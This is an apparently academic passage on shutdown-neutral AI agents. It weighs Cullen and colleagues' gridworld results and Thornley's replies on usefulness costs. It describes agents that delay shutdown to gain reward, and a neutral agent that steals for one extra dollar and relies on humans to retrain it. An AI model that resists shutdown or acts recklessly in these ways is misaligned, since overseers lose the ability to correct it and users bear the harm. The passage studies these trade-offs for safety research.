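The loss can be large. In one of Cullen and colleagues' grids, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 4 in a long run. An ordinary agent always delays the shutdown and gets 4, while a perfectly neutral and useful one averages 3. Thorstad notes that making the long run more valuable increases the loss without limit. But an agent that chooses evenly between two lengths can lose at most half of the best score, and with ten lengths it can lose at most nine tenths. Cullen and colleagues accept that the number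 of coins would be a more natural measure of usefulness, but they avoid it because a high score would require the agent to prefer long runs, the preference they want to remove.

Thornley's 2025 paper answers a similar objection, which compares the agent to a driver who won't pay 10 dollars to protect a parked car because the windscreen will either be smashed or not. The driver is wrong because an intact windscreen is worth more than 10 dollars to them. A neutral agent doesn't prefer a longer run, so it makes no mistake by its own preferences. But the user may still have wanted the longer run, and the agent wouldn't make even a small effort to ask for another hour if asking did nothing else for its task.

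An example in the same paper shows the competence cost most clearly. An agent can earn its user 1 dollar by working or 2 by stealing, and it earns another 100 if it is still running afterwards. It has a 99 per cent chance of still running if it works and a 1 per cent chance if it steals, so working earns 100 dollars on average and stealing earns 3. The neutral agent steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not the agent keeps running. It gives up an average of 97 dollars that it could have earned by behaving acceptably, without resisting anybody.

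Thornley accepts this recklessness as a drawback but replies that the agent at least lets people shut it down. They can then retrain it to value stealing at 0, which makes working better at both lengths. Retraining works for theft, which people will notice and want to penalise anyway, but it works less well when the behaviour that leads to a shutdown is harmless in itself, such as running a noisy job late at night, because the designers have to find each such case and write a penalty for it.
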